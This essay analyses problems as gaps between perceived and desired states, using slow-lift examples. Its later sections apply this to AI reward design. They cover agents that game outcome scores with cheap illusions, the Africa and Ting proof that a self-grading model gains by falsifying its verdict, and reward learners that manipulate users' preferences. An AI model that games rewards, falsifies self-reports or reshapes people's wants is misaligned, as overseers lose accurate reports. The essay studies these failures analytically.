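# The three ways a problem can go away: changing reality, perception or desire

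## What it means to call a problem a gap

Writers on management, engineering design and problem-solving usually define a problem as a gap between how things are and how somebody wants them to be. They differ over what belongs at each end of the gap, and therefore over what has to happen before a problem counts as gone.

One widely repeated definition comes from Gause and Weinberg's *Are Your Lights On?* (1990, first published in 1982), a book for people who develop products and computer systems. It defines a problem as "a difference between things as desired and things as perceived". *What is a problem?*, UC Irvine's course notes on requirements engineering (the work of finding out what a system must do before anyone builds it), opens with almost the same sentence. A problem in this sense can go away because the world changes, because the person who has it comes to see the world differently,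 or because that person comes to want something else.

The older management definition leaves perception out. Charles Kepner and Benjamin Tregoe developed a training course for managers in 1958 and described their method in a 1965 book. Homyak's *Kepner-Tregoe plus networks* (1970) gave its basic concept as a deviation between what should be happening and what is happening. The firm that bears their names still teaches this, and Kepner-Tregoe's *Updated ATS Process Cards* (2025) add two conditions: nobody knows the cause of the deviation, and people need to know it in order to act. Kepner-Tregoe's *The New Rational Manager* (2021) therefore excludes the case of a team that cannot meet its deadline with its present staff and cannot get permission to hire, though most people would call this a problem. The team has a decision to make but nothing to explain. Gause and Weinberg's definition includes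 the case, since the team expects to finish late and wants to finish on time.

The larger difference is the word "perceived". Under the older definition, an inspector with a specification and a measuring instrument could establish the deviation without asking anybody how they felt about it. Under Gause and Weinberg's, the facts matter only through what somebody believes them to be. Kepner-Tregoe's cards call a feeling that something needs doing a "concern" and keep "problem" for the deviation. Gause and Weinberg's definition also replaces "should", which can come from a contract, a law or a production target, with "desired", which ties the standard to a person.

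Before Gause and Weinberg, Kenyon's *A Definition of "Problem"* (1971) described a problem as a difference between a sentient being's perception of a state and its will about that state. The contrast has since reached management teaching, where a Southern Cross University study guide has students distinguish "perceptual" from "diagnostic" definitions of a problem.

### Why a problem needs an owner

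A problem defined by perception and desire must have an owner, the person or group who does the perceiving and desiring. Under this definition, a lift that takes four minutes to arrive becomes a problem only when someone notices the wait and wants it to be shorter.

The book opens with a 73-storey office tower whose tenants find the lifts badly inadequate. A reader who assumes the problem is the tenants' will think of faster lifts, new shafts or staggered working hours. Treating the landlord as the client suggests other solutions, such as persuading the tenants that they need the exercise of climbing stairs, or burning the building down and collecting the insurance.

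The people affected by a slow lift want different things, according to a reader's notes on *Are Your Lights On?* (2020). The tenants want to spend less time waiting. The landlord wants the complaints to stop, or at least not to hear them, and it becomes a problem for him only when his wife speaks sharply to him. The messengers who carry the mail want to finish their rounds with little time, effort and aggravation; when they make no progress, they start rumours about labour law and unions, and management acts. So there are at least three quantities that somebody wants to reduce: minutes of waiting, complaints that reach the landlord, and the time a mail round takes. A faster lift would probably reduce all three, while a secretary who threw the complaints away would reduce only the number that reach the landlord.

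Naming the owner also shows when a request does not yet state a problem. Weinberg's *A Universal Starting Point for Problem-Solving* (2011), adapted from a later book on requirements, uses the definition as a template for project ideas. An idea fits only if it includes what somebody perceives, who perceives it, and what that person desires. In one case, a university dean announced a need to attract more students. Some of the faculty thought this meant outstanding students, some thought it meant enough students to support more teaching assistants, and others thought it meant students to fill the empty dormitories. They argued for months. The dean wanted to reject a larger share of applicants so that the state legislature would think better of the university and raise its funding. Once the faculty knew this, they found several ways to do it, none of which raised enrolment.

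The dean's case also shows that "perceived" means perceived by the problem's owner. For the dean, the legislators' opinion of the university is a fact about the world, so a campaign that misleads them changes the dean's world but leaves the dean's own perception accurate.

A group can own a problem too, although the dean's faculty shows how easily its members can use the same sentence for different wants. Kilmann and Mitroff (1979), in *Problem Defining and the Consulting Process*, called the probability of solving the wrong problem the "Type III error", and thought that consultants ran this risk whenever they accepted one manager's account of what was wrong. For a hotel with slow lifts, they proposed gathering fifteen to twenty people, including engineers, psychologists, decorators and some of the waiting guests. Each kind of person would form a separate group and write its own definition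 of the problem. The groups would then attack one another's assumptions, and a smaller mixed group would choose one definition or merge several. This procedure gives the parties a definition they can work with, but it cannot guarantee that they all want the same thing afterwards. Kilmann and Mitroff also conceded that people can only estimate the Type III error subjectively.

### The gap in symbols

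For a quantity that ought to be small, such as waiting time, the definition comes down to a line of arithmetic. Let W be the actual state of the world and D the level that the owner wants. Let b be the owner's perception error, which is what the owner perceives minus what is the case. The owner then perceives W + b, and

gap = W + b − D, counted as zero when the result is negative.

The owner thinks things are worse than they are when b is positive and better than they are when b is negative. Negative results count as zero because a wait shorter than the tenant asked for is not a problem. For a quantity that should be large, such as a wage, the signs reverse and the gap is D − (W + b).

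Suppose a tenant wants to wait no longer than 60 seconds. The figures below are invented. The last column compares the actual wait with the wanted one, leaving out perception.

| Case | W | b | Perceived wait, W + b | Gap | Actual excess, W − D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate perception | 90 | 0 | 90 | 30 | 30 |
| Exaggerated wait | 90 | +30 | 120 | 60 | 30 |
| Phantom problem | 50 | +30 | 80 | 20 | 0 |
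| Unnoticed excess | 90 | −40 | 50 | 0 | 30 |

If the tenant's want were the standard, the should-against-actual definition would measure the actual excess. When both figures are above zero, they differ by b. The tenant cannot observe b, however. Someone who complains of a two-minute wait is reporting W + b as a single number, and it takes a stopwatch to separate W from b.

D stands for the level the problem's owner wants or will accept. For this tenant, 60 seconds is the longest acceptable wait, not the ideal one. Kilmann and Mitroff defined a problem as a discrepancy between what is and what could or should be, and added that people experience a problem only when the discrepancy passes a certain size. People at a firm in an industry where workers often change jobs may expect to lose 15 per cent of staff each year and not worry about it, but a loss of 40 per cent would alarm them. In the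 notation, D includes this threshold.

Gause and Weinberg call the third row of the table a phantom problem. Another reader's summary of *Are Your Lights On?* explains the term as a discomfort that comes mainly from perceptions, and the book insists that phantom problems are real problems. They are real by its definition, because the gap is above zero and the tenant is annoyed. In an example from the 2020 notes, a person feels cold, sees on the thermostat that the room is quite warm, and no longer has a problem.

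That example works only if the person wanted the room to be warm. Someone who wanted to feel warm, and still shivers after reading the thermostat, has the same problem as before, because for them W is the feeling and the air temperature is only one of its causes. We can't say whether a perception is mistaken until we know which quantity the owner cares about. With feelings there may be very little room for b, since it is hard to be wrong about whether you feel cold.

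### Three views of what a problem is

The choice between "actual" and "perceived" reflects an older dispute about knowledge. In *A Note on the Concept of 'Problem'*, Landry (1995) contrasted three views of what a problem is, usually called objectivist, subjectivist and constructivist. He traced each to a major tradition in epistemology and observed that they often lead to different strategies for action. To an objectivist, a problem is a condition of the world that people discover, and it is gone when the condition is gone; in the lift case, W has to fall. To a subjectivist, the problem is the owner's dissatisfaction, which can end through a change in W, b or D. To a constructivist, people make a problem out of what they meet in the world and the purposes they bring to it, often while bargaining with others who have a stake. On this view, the lift problem is gone only if tenants, landlord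 and messengers settle on an account of the lifts in which nothing needs fixing, and timing the lifts could still undermine that account. Kepner and Tregoe's definition is close to the objectivist view. Gause and Weinberg's is mostly subjectivist, though they move somewhat towards constructivism by asking every party what its problem is.

### The danger nobody has noticed

The main objection to the perceptual definition is that it excludes harm the owner does not perceive. Suppose a faulty boiler has raised the carbon monoxide in a flat to 100 parts per million. The tenant wants no more than 10, but the gas has no smell and she believes there is none. Her perception error is −100, so W + b − D is −10 and the gap counts as zero. Under this definition she has no problem, although most people would say she has a serious one and does not know it.

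Ordinary usage supports the view that a problem can exist before anyone recognises it. *Identifying New Design Problems*, a paper on engineering undergraduates, describes a well-known model of decision-making in which "problem recognition" means realising that an opportunity, problem or crisis exists, which implies that it was already there. Even Gause and Weinberg sometimes write this way. The publisher's list of maxims from their book includes one from the seventh chapter, that the trickiest part of certain problems is "just recognizing their existence".

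A defender of the definition can argue that the problem belongs to someone else. If a gas engineer has read the meter, or a neighbour's detector is sounding, somebody perceives 100 parts per million and wants less, and the problem is theirs until the tenant hears of it. This covers many cases, including most of those in which an outsider says "she has a problem and doesn't know it", but not a danger that nobody has noticed.

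Another reply is to count what the owner would perceive if she were fully informed. This gives the answer people expect, but it abandons the definition. A fully informed owner has a perception error of zero, so the gap becomes W − D, which is the should-against-actual definition with the owner's want as the standard. Someone who argues this way has conceded that the world matters directly and no longer needs the word "perceived" in the definition.

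We can keep the definition if we separate problems from dangers. The gas in the flat can kill the tenant whatever she believes, but under this definition only a gap that somebody experiences counts as a problem. There is a practical case for using the word this way, because people look for a remedy when they experience a gap. The tenant will not call an engineer about gas she does not suspect. But anyone who adopts this usage can no longer infer from the absence of a problem that nothing is wrong, and has to find out about W − D by some means other than asking the owner.

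## The three ways the gap can close

In the earlier example of the tenant who exaggerates her wait for the lift, the invented figures were 90 seconds for W, +30 for b and 60 for D, so the gap is 60 seconds.

To close the gap, something has to change at least one of those three numbers.

| What happens | W | b | Perceived wait, W + b | D | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 90 | +30 | 120 | 60 | 60 |
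| The landlord installs faster lifts | 30 | +30 | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| The landlord hangs mirrors in the lobby | 90 | −30 | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| The tenant comes to accept two minutes | 90 | +30 | 120 | 120 | 0 |
| A little of each | 70 | +10 | 80 | 80 | 0 |

Faster lifts close the gap by changing reality, since they shorten the wait. If mirrors make the wait seem shorter, they close the gap by changing the tenant's perception, while the actual wait stays at 90 seconds. If the tenant comes to accept a two-minute wait, the gap closes because the tenant's desire has changed.

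Changing reality is harder than it looks here, because the tenant perceives every wait as 30 seconds longer than it is. She would accept a wait of 60 seconds, so the new lifts have to bring the actual wait down to 30. If they brought it down only to 60, she would perceive 90 and still complain.

In the last row, each change removes 20 of the 60 seconds, so each one's contribution is clear. But if the landlord installs the fast lifts and the tenant also comes to accept two minutes, either change would have been enough alone, and there is no single right way to divide the credit between them.

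This tenant is very patient by the standards of the lift industry. Theresa Christy of the Otis Elevator Company told Marketplace's *The art of elevatoring* (2012) that the industry had used 20 seconds as its "magic number" for over 50 years. A New Yorker article quoted in *Elevators* gives an average of about 18 seconds for American offices and says people in hotels and blocks of flats tolerate 10 or 20 seconds more between lifts. So D depends partly on the kind of building, and a lift that annoys office workers might cause no problem in a block of flats.

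### The story of the mirrors

The mirrors come from a story that management writers have repeated for decades. Benjamin (2020), in *Ackoff’s lift and Rory Sutherland’s fantasy…*, quotes the version that the operations researcher Russell Ackoff published in 1999. The tenants of a large office building complained about the lifts. Consultants found that the average wait was too long, and considered adding lifts, buying faster ones and installing computer controls. None of these proved satisfactory, and the engineers declared the problem unsolvable. A young psychologist in the building's personnel department thought that the people waiting were bored, and suggested putting mirrors in the lift lobbies so that they could look at themselves and, discreetly, at one another. The complaints stopped, and some of the tenants who had complained congratulated the management on improving the service.

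The details change from one telling to the next. Signal v. Noise (2008) reprinted a version set in a New York building too old to justify the cost of an engineering solution. Maister (1985), in *The Psychology of Waiting Lines*, quotes Sasser and colleagues' account of an unnamed "well-known hotel group". Curtin (2013), in *How to Ease the Tension When Guests Have to Wait*, has residents instead of office workers, credits the idea to somebody's brother, and puts the cost of the mirrors at $5,216.

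Nobody in these accounts names the building, and attempts to trace the story have had little success. Pål GD asked in *Do mirrors decrease perceived waiting time* whether it had ever happened, and the only answer traced it back to Sasser and colleagues' 1979 text. A commenter at Signal v. Noise remembered reading it in the late 1960s in the work of Edward de Bono, who popularised lateral thinking. If that memory is right, the story is older than the hotel version. In INFORMS's *Russ Ackoff’s Parable* (2010), a column written as a conversation between analysts, one character says nobody knows who had the idea, though some people suspect one of Ackoff's students. Christy called the mirrors an urban myth and said she had never used them. A Washington Post article, republished by IOL as *What you hate about queues*, left open whether the story was real or a parable. *Waiting game*, from the Darden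 business school, nevertheless presents it as something a landlord discovered in the 1950s.

The story is therefore poor evidence that mirrors work. It includes no measured waits and no count of complaints before and after the mirrors were installed. It serves here as an illustration, and testing whether occupied people perceive waits as shorter takes experiments.

Even if every detail were true, we would not know which of the three numbers the mirrors changed. If the tenants came to believe that the lifts were quicker, b fell. The congratulations in Ackoff's version suggest this, and so do Curtin's residents, who described the unchanged lifts as "Much faster". If the tenants knew that the wait had not changed but no longer minded it, D rose. The psychologist's diagnosis allows a third reading, in which the tenants wanted to be less bored and had never cared much about the length of the wait.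 In that case W is the amount of boredom, and the mirrors reduced it, so they were as much a repair as a new motor would have been.

### Changing the world

The world can change because somebody repairs it, because the owner waits for it to change, or because somebody moves the trouble elsewhere.

A repair can work without changing the part that seems to be at fault. Wedell-Wedellsborg, in *What's Your Problem*, suggests treating a slow lift as a problem of peak demand and staggering people's lunch breaks. The lift moves no faster, but W falls because fewer people want the lift at once. Repairs also differ in how long they last. *What are problems and what should we do about them* contrasts filling a tooth, which deals with the current cavity, with brushing regularly and eating fewer sweets, which deal with the cause of the next one.

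In a Hacker News discussion of Andreas Fragner's essay *Three ways to solve problems*, readers raised waiting as a possible fourth way. One gave the example of a blocked road that will be clear in a few days. Another had thought of building an AI coding tool in 2022, procrastinated, and then found that other people had built several. In both cases the world changed without any effort by the problem's owner, so this is still the world route, but the gap stays open in the meantime and can widen. For example, the tower in Gause and Weinberg's opening chapter still has empty offices, and every new tenant would lengthen the queue for the lifts.

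Time can also change the problem's owner. A third reader schedules angry emails for the following day, in case the matter no longer seems to be a problem by morning. By then, the reader may see it differently or want something else, even if the situation hasn't changed.

Moving the trouble to someone else closes one person's gap by widening another's. Suppose the landlord reserves some of the lifts for the upper floors. The wait there falls from 90 seconds to 30, and the wait on the lower floors rises from 90 to 150. If everyone still overestimates the wait by 30 seconds and accepts 60, an upper-floor tenant's gap falls from 60 seconds to 0 and a lower-floor tenant's rises from 60 to 120. The two gaps add up to 120 seconds before and after. The upstairs tenant would be right to say her problem had gone away because the world changed.

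Gause and Weinberg accept that passing a problem on can be sensible, since the recipient may be better placed to solve it. They even recommend giving a problem to someone who could solve it but does not yet have it. The messengers in their tower did this when their rumours about unions brought the slow lifts to the management's attention. A Hacker News reader proposed a cruder version, making a problem worse so that somebody else fixes it, and another thought of people who enlarge potholes until the road gets repaired. Once a pothole is larger than the highway department will accept, the department has a problem too. Enlarging the pothole and repairing it both change the world, although enlarging it widens the gap for the problem's original owner.

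### Correcting a perception, or distorting it

A phantom problem goes away when the owner's perception becomes accurate. The tenant who will accept a 60-second wait, waits 50 seconds and thinks it was 80 needs only a stopwatch, just as the person who felt cold needed only a thermostat. Maister saw something similar at an airport, where passengers for a shuttle flight without reserved seats had formed an agitated queue long before departure, until an attendant announced that the plane was big enough for all of them, as it had been all along.

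People who don't recognise a phantom problem may try to change reality instead. In the notes on Gause and Weinberg, the person who feels cold might blame illness, go to bed early and take medicine they don't need.

Correcting perception closes the gap only if the world was already acceptable, that is, if W was no greater than D. For the tenant with the 90-second wait, an accurate perception would only narrow the gap from 60 seconds to 30, because the lift really is slower than she will accept. Changing her perception can close the rest only if she underestimates the wait. The mirrors in the table therefore close half the gap by removing her 30-second overestimate and the other half by making her underestimate the wait by 30 seconds.

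Correcting a perception can also open a gap. A carbon monoxide meter would give the tenant with the faulty boiler a gap of 90 parts per million where she had none.

Maister also describes a walk-in clinic that had a nurse meet each patient on arrival and record their name and symptoms. This did not change how long people waited for treatment, yet surveys found patients pleased with the "reduced waiting times". According to Maister, the patients felt the clinic had entered them into its system. If they were estimating the time until treatment, their perception had become less accurate, but if they considered the wait over once the nurse had seen them, it really was shorter and they perceived it accurately.

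Some measures work in two of these ways at once. Restaurants hand menus to people in the queue, which makes the wait seem shorter. Guests are also ready to order when they sit down, so the service itself takes less time.

### Changing what the owner wants

Wants can change because the owner learns something, gives up hope of anything better, or comes under somebody else's influence.

In Maister's example of learning, he waits more patiently for a taxi he has phoned for on a snowy morning than he would in summer, because he understands the reason for the delay. Learning can also make people want more. A tenant who visits a building where the lifts arrive in 20 seconds may come back unwilling to accept anything longer, and her gap grows from 60 seconds to 100 even though her own lift hasn't changed. Gause and Weinberg add that people seldom know what they want until they get what they asked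 for. A landlord who cuts the wait to the 60 seconds the tenants requested may find that they mostly wanted the lift to be reliable.

Resignation means the owner stops holding out for something better. In the New York version of the mirror story, the engineers told management that it would have to live with the slow lifts permanently. Maister describes a patient who hears that the doctor will be thirty minutes late, is annoyed, and then accepts the delay as inevitable. This case overlaps with learning, because the patient has learned that no shorter wait is available, but that gives no reason to think thirty minutes is a reasonable time.

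Resignation is easy to confuse with failing to notice because writers call both "habituation," psychologists' term for a weakening response to anything constant or slow to change. *How the Brain Encourages Us to Ignore Rising Injustice* (The New York Times, 2024) gives the example of a café that smells strongly of coffee when you enter and of nothing twenty minutes later, because your olfactory neurons have stopped firing. This is a change in perception. In CNN's *New ways to count your blessings*, the neuroscientist Tali Sharot describes people in a country without freedom or good health care who get used to what is bad instead of struggling against it. Some may no longer notice how bad it is, while others may know but have stopped expecting better, in which case their desire has changed. Sharot points out that habituation also relieves the pressure to change things, so closing the gap this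 way can make people less likely to fix the problem.

Other people can change what someone will accept without changing how that person perceives the thing itself. Maister reports that some restaurants quote a longer wait than they expect, so that guests who agree to it are pleased when they sit down early. Richard Larson, who studies queues at MIT, says Disney's parks do much the same. In IOL's example, visitors who expected to queue for an hour are pleasantly surprised to finish in 45 minutes. They may know exactly how long they waited, but the false figure changed the standard they compared the wait with. A misleading statement can therefore close a gap while b stays at zero.

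Maister generalises from such cases with a formula, S = P − E, in which satisfaction is perception minus expectation. He tells managers to attend to what they did for the client, what the client perceived and what the client expected, and he says all three can be managed. These are close to W, b and D, but an expectation is a forecast and may differ from what a person wants. A commuter whose train is ten minutes late every day expects the delay and still wants the train to be on time. Another ten-minute delay leaves her neither satisfied nor dissatisfied by Maister's formula, but she still has a problem by Gause and Weinberg's definition.

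### Looking for a fourth way

The gap is W + b − D, so for one owner and one quantity it can close only if at least one of the three numbers changes. In that narrow sense, the list is complete. A fourth way would have to involve something the formula leaves out, and people have proposed several candidates.

Fragner's essay starts from Weinberg's definition of a problem, but two summaries of the essay give different lists of ways to solve one. stdlib's *Three ways to solve problems* lists moving the world, shifting one's perception of it and adjusting the desired state, which is the division used here. 42point2's *Three Approaches to Problem-Solving Based on Gerald Weinberg's Definition* lists changing the perceived state, changing the desired state and deciding that the difference does not matter. The second list groups faster lifts with mirrors, since both change the perceived state, and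 this leaves room for indifference as a separate way. The first summary treats realising that things are close enough, or that the problem isn't worth tackling now, as a change of perception.

Neither summary distinguishes lowering a standard from lowering a problem's priority. A founder may look at her start-up's untidy accounts and decide that they are good enough. She now accepts more untidiness, so the gap has closed by the desire route. Or she may decide that the accounts are a mess but that shipping the product comes first. She has put the problem lower on her list, but she still considers the accounts unsatisfactory, so the gap is as wide as before.

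We could separate indifference from D by multiplying the gap by a fourth quantity, a weight for how much the owner cares about it. Indifference would then be a weight of zero. A tenant who accepts a two-minute wait has a problem again when the perceived wait reaches three minutes, but a tenant with a weight of zero would not mind waiting an hour. Few people are that indifferent, so most people who decide that something "doesn't matter" are probably changing D.

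Another reader on Hacker News suggested solving a related problem that gives 80 per cent of the benefit for 20 per cent of the cost. This combines changing reality with changing desire. Suppose the landlord can cheaply reduce the wait from 90 seconds to 60, which the tenant perceives as 90, and she agrees to accept that. The shorter wait closes half of the 60-second gap, and her change of mind closes the other half. In the same discussion, someone imagined automating a ten-step process, getting stuck on the last step, and realising that it was needed only for rare cases that nobody minded dropping. Without those cases the process is fully automatic, though it is not the one they set out to automate.

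Reframing a problem replaces the quantity that W and D measure. Wedell-Wedellsborg argues that the point of reframing is to find a better problem to solve, and that looking for the "real" one can mislead. Whether reframing closes the gap depends on the problem's owner. If the tenants had minded the boredom all along, the psychologist was the first to describe their want correctly, and his mirrors closed the gap by changing the world. If they had minded the length of the wait and somebody persuaded them to mind the boredom instead, their want changed. But if only the psychologist adopted the new description, he solved a problem the tenants did not have, and theirs remained. One commenter at Signal v. Noise suspected something like this, and objected that the tenants had asked for faster lifts and got mirrors to preen in.

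A person can also change reality by passing the problem to someone else. If the landlord's problem is the number of complaints that reach him, he can sell the building. The complaints then go to the buyer, so W falls to zero for the landlord and rises for the buyer. The formula describes each person's gap separately.

It is harder to say which way the gap closed when a group owns the problem. Suppose that everyone in the building perceives a wait of 120 seconds, that half of the tenants will accept only 60, and that the other half will accept 120. The impatient half moves out, and people who will accept 120 take over their offices. The tenants are now all content, and the average D has risen from 90 to 120. If we treat "the tenants" as a single owner, the gap has closed by the desire route, even though nobody has changed their mind. The people who left still want a wait of no more than 60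 seconds, and may or may not have found a faster lift.

A problem can also go away when its owner ceases to exist, the only candidate for a fourth route that does not reduce to the other three. If the carbon monoxide kills the tenant after she has read the meter, W is still 100 parts per million, but she no longer perceives the gas or wants less of it. Since b and D no longer exist, the gap is undefined rather than zero. Her problem has gone away without the gap closing, because a problem needs an owner.

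## Why the outcome does not show which way was taken

Suppose the landlord works out the tenant's gap twice, a month apart, and finds that it has fallen from 60 seconds to zero. He can't tell from this whether the lifts have become faster. If ΔW, Δb and ΔD are the changes in the three numbers over the month, then

change in gap = ΔW + Δb − ΔD,

as long as W + b − D doesn't fall below zero. The landlord knows that the left side is −60. The right side has three unknowns, and one equation cannot determine three unknowns.

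| What happened | ΔW | Δb | ΔD | Change in gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The lifts became faster | −60 | 0 | 0 | −60 |
| Mirrors made the wait seem shorter | 0 | −60 | 0 | −60 |
| The tenant came to accept two minutes | 0 | 0 | +60 | −60 |
| The lifts became slower, but mirrors more than hid it | +30 | −90 | 0 | −60 |
| The tenant became stricter, but the lifts improved even more | −80 | 0 | −20 | −60 |

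Anyone can extend the table indefinitely by choosing two of the changes and working out the third. In the fourth row, the gap closes even though the actual wait rises from 90 seconds to two minutes.

Because of the cut-off at zero, the landlord also can't tell whether the lift just meets the tenant's standard or beats it by half a minute.

Timing the wait with a stopwatch would only partly show which way was taken. If the wait is still 90 seconds, the lifts haven't improved, so the tenant must think the wait is shorter, or accept a longer one, or a little of both. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar confusion in reward learning, where a program infers what people want from their choices or ratings. These programs are generally built on the assumption that people know the relevant facts, so they treat people's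 mistakes as evidence of what they want. After observing a weak chess player, such a program might infer that the player is trying to lose. The same moves could come from a player who wants to lose and sees how to do it, or from one who wants to win but misjudges the position.

### Why cost decides

Suppose the landlord pays a contractor to deal with the lifts, or sets a machine to do it, and scores the work with an outcome-only objective, a score that depends only on how much of the gap remains at the end. Every row of the table then gets the same score, so the score gives the contractor no reason to prefer one row to another. If something else affects the choice, it is usually cost.

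Let the score, or reward, be

reward = −gap − 0.1 × cost,

and let the costs, in invented units, be 100 for faster lifts, 10 for mirrors and 20 for persuading the tenant to accept two minutes.

| Action | Gap left | Cost | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60 | 0 | −60 |
| Faster lifts | 0 | 100 | −10 |
| Mirrors | 0 | 10 | −1 |
| Persuasion | 0 | 20 | −2 |

The mirrors earn the highest reward, and no weight on cost makes the lifts the best choice. If the weight is 0.001 instead of 0.1, the mirrors still come first, by 0.01 over persuasion and 0.09 over the lifts. If the weight is zero, all three methods tie. If it is above 6, doing nothing comes first, because even the mirrors' weighted cost is then more than the 60 points they gain.

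This result comes from the prices, not from a bias in the score toward illusions. If the lifts are slow because of a loose wire that an electrician can fix for 5, the repair earns −0.5 and beats the mirrors. A contractor working to maximize this score will repair the lifts whenever that is the cheapest way to close the gap.

The lifts aren't necessarily the best choice when the mirrors fall short, either. Suppose the mirrors can take only 40 seconds off the perceived wait. Alone, they now earn −21, which is worse than the lifts. But the contractor could also persuade the tenant to accept 80 seconds instead of 60, which might cost a third as much as persuading her to accept two minutes. Together, the two measures would cost about 17 and earn −1.7, which is much better than the lifts.

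The landlord could make the lifts rank first by charging more than 90 units extra for the mirrors and more than 80 extra for persuasion. But he would have to know which method the contractor had used, and he can't tell that from the gap.

Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, tested a charge of this kind on reinforcement-learning agents, which are programs that learn by trial and error to increase a numerical reward. In a small grid world, the agents earned up to 1 point for picking up a key, unlocking a door and reaching a goal. They also had three artificial "needs" that grew over time, which they could relieve by seeing new views, picking things up and opening doors. Each agent earned extra reward when its needs fell. Metoyer then added an action that reset all the needs to zero. The task was learned in 71 of 80 training runs without this action and in 2 of 80 with it. In one version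 of the set-up, Metoyer also varied the penalty for using the action. With no penalty, 1 run in 20 learned the task; with a penalty of 0.01 per use, 3 did; and with penalties of 0.1 and 1, all 20 did. Metoyer had predicted that the agents would keep using the action at 0.1, so the right penalty was hard to guess in advance.

The charge worked because the program recorded every press, which is information our landlord lacks. In the lift example, the contractor who hangs mirrors gets the best score he can, but Metoyer's agents did not. With the best strategies Metoyer checked, an agent would press once or twice and still reach the goal, earning about twice as much as the trained agents did. The result is therefore evidence that, during learning, an easy way to close a gap can stop an agent from finding the task, even when doing the task earns more.

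### Scoring the report instead of the gap

The landlord can't observe the gap that the tenant experiences. He has her verdict, meaning her own report of whether the problem is gone or how much of it remains. Let e be the reported gap minus the gap she experiences. Then, while both are above zero,

reported gap = W + b − D + e.

Relying on the reported gap adds a fourth unknown and another way to succeed. The tenant may understate the gap because she is polite, tired of filling in forms, or afraid. A secretary can also reduce the reported gap to zero by throwing away her complaint. Suppose the contractor spends 1 unit on hinting that tenants who complain may not get their leases renewed, and the complaints stop. If the score uses the reported gap, the hint earns −0.1, which is better than everything in the table. The tenant still perceives a wait of 120 seconds and accepts only 60. She has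 stopped reporting her problem, but it hasn't gone away by any of the three routes.

The extreme case is a party that writes its own verdict. Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, prove that under certain conditions such a party should always falsify it. Suppose that each step earns a reward between 0 and 1, that falsifying always earns 1, and that honest work earns at most r, which is less than 1. Rewards further in the future count for less, by a factor γ per step. Falsifying at every step is then worth

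1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ).

Working honestly for one step and acting optimally afterwards is worth at most r + γ/(1 − γ), where r is the most an honest step can earn. This is at least 1 − r below the maximum return of 1/(1 − γ), a gap that is above zero for any γ. If honest work earns at most 0.9 per step, each honest step lowers the return from that point on by at least 0.1.

The proof assumes that falsifying is always possible, always works and carries no penalty. An owner who audits some of the reports can break these assumptions. If honest work could also earn 1, it would tie with falsifying, as the lifts and mirrors do before we count their cost. When Africa and Ting trained two small language models on grades that the models gave themselves, the grades rose well above the quality of the work.

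### What the final state can and cannot show

So far the score has depended only on the gap or on a report of it. An end-state objective may depend on anything that is true at the end, including what is in the owner's mind, so it can distinguish improving the lifts from hanging mirrors. The actual wait is 30 seconds once the lifts improve, but still 90 if the landlord hangs mirrors or the tenant comes to accept two minutes. A score that subtracts a point for every second of actual waiting above the original 60 gives improving the lifts 0 and each of the other two −30.

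Two histories that end alike are harder to separate. Suppose an engineer shows the tenant that the shaft can't take a faster motor, and after thinking it over she decides that two minutes is reasonable. Or the landlord hints about her lease until she stops expecting anything better. Either way she ends up with W at 90, b at +30 and D at 120. Many people would say that only the engineer treated her fairly, but a score based only on those three numbers would be the same in both cases.

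A defender of end-state objectives can point out that the two histories end differently. The tenant remembers the hints, the landlord's letter is in a drawer, and she trusts him less than she did. If the laws of physics are reversible, a complete description of the present would even determine the past, but nobody can write a score in terms of the position of every atom. In practice a score would have to use a few traces, such as the letter and the tenant's memory, and these can disappear. People often forget how they came to accept something, and a landlord whose score depended on the letter would have a reason to shred it.

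A history-dependent objective avoids relying on surviving traces, because the score may depend on the steps themselves.

| Kind of objective | What the score may depend on | Lifts or mirrors | Explanation or pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome-only | The gap, or the reported gap, at the end | Same score | Same score |
| End-state | Anything true at the end | Scores can differ | Same score if no trace remains |
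| History-dependent | Anything true at the end, and the steps that led there | Scores can differ | Scores can differ |

*History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) develops the mathematics of such preferences for Markov decision processes, the standard model of choices made one step at a time. Someone with these preferences can value the same future plan differently after a traumatic past than after an elating one. So the tenant could prefer two-minute waits after an honest explanation to two-minute waits after a threat.

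The boundary between the last two kinds of objective depends on what counts as part of the state. Carroll and colleagues prove that any score on a history can be converted into a score on a final state. They attach a full record of past events to the state, give no reward until the last step, and then score the record. The conversion works because nobody inside the model can alter the record, but real records can be altered, as when a landlord rewrites a maintenance log.

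Even a complete history may not settle which changes were acceptable. Carroll and colleagues describe Bob, whom a recommendation system can turn into a conspiracy theorist. At first he values being left alone at 10 and seeing conspiracy content at −100, but afterwards he values being left alone at −100 and the content at 100. They also describe Diana, who doesn't want her automated trainer to nudge her into exercising when she is tired, but is glad of the nudges once she has energy. Diana's numbers and the order of events are the same as Bob's, so any rule that uses only the formal history must treat the two alike. Yet many people would object to what happened to Bob and approve of what happened to Diana. One problem is that the formal description leaves out how the system influenced each of them. A longer description could include it, but someone would still have to decide which kinds of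 influence are acceptable.

### More raters, later verdicts and finer scales

Collecting more or better ratings does not show how the gap was closed. A finer scale only measures W + b − D more precisely. If the landlord replaces five stars with a hundred points, he may notice a gap of 3 seconds that he would otherwise have missed. But once the gap is closed, it is zero whether lifts or mirrors closed it.

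Averaging more tenants' estimates reduces independent errors. If a hundred tenants misjudge the same wait independently, with a standard deviation of 30 seconds, the standard deviation of their average is 3 seconds. But the mirrors shift everyone's estimate in the same direction, so averaging doesn't remove the shift. If each estimate falls by 60 seconds, so does the average. Asking more people also adds unknowns, since each tenant has their own b and D. A hundred tenants who use the same lifts give a hundred equations with 201 unknowns, two for each tenant and one for the wait they share.

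A few well-chosen raters can reveal more than a large crowd. If a courier who enters by a lobby without mirrors finds the wait as long as ever, the mirrors have probably changed other people's perception of the wait. But the courier may just be harder to please, so asking how long the wait was would be better than asking how satisfactory it was.

A later verdict can show that a change has worn off. When the tenants get bored with the mirrors, b may return to +30 and the gap to 60. In another example from Carroll and colleagues, clickbait pleases users at first but leaves them disillusioned with later recommendations. A system will choose clickbait if it looks only one step ahead, but can avoid it by looking further. Carroll and colleagues report that this was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

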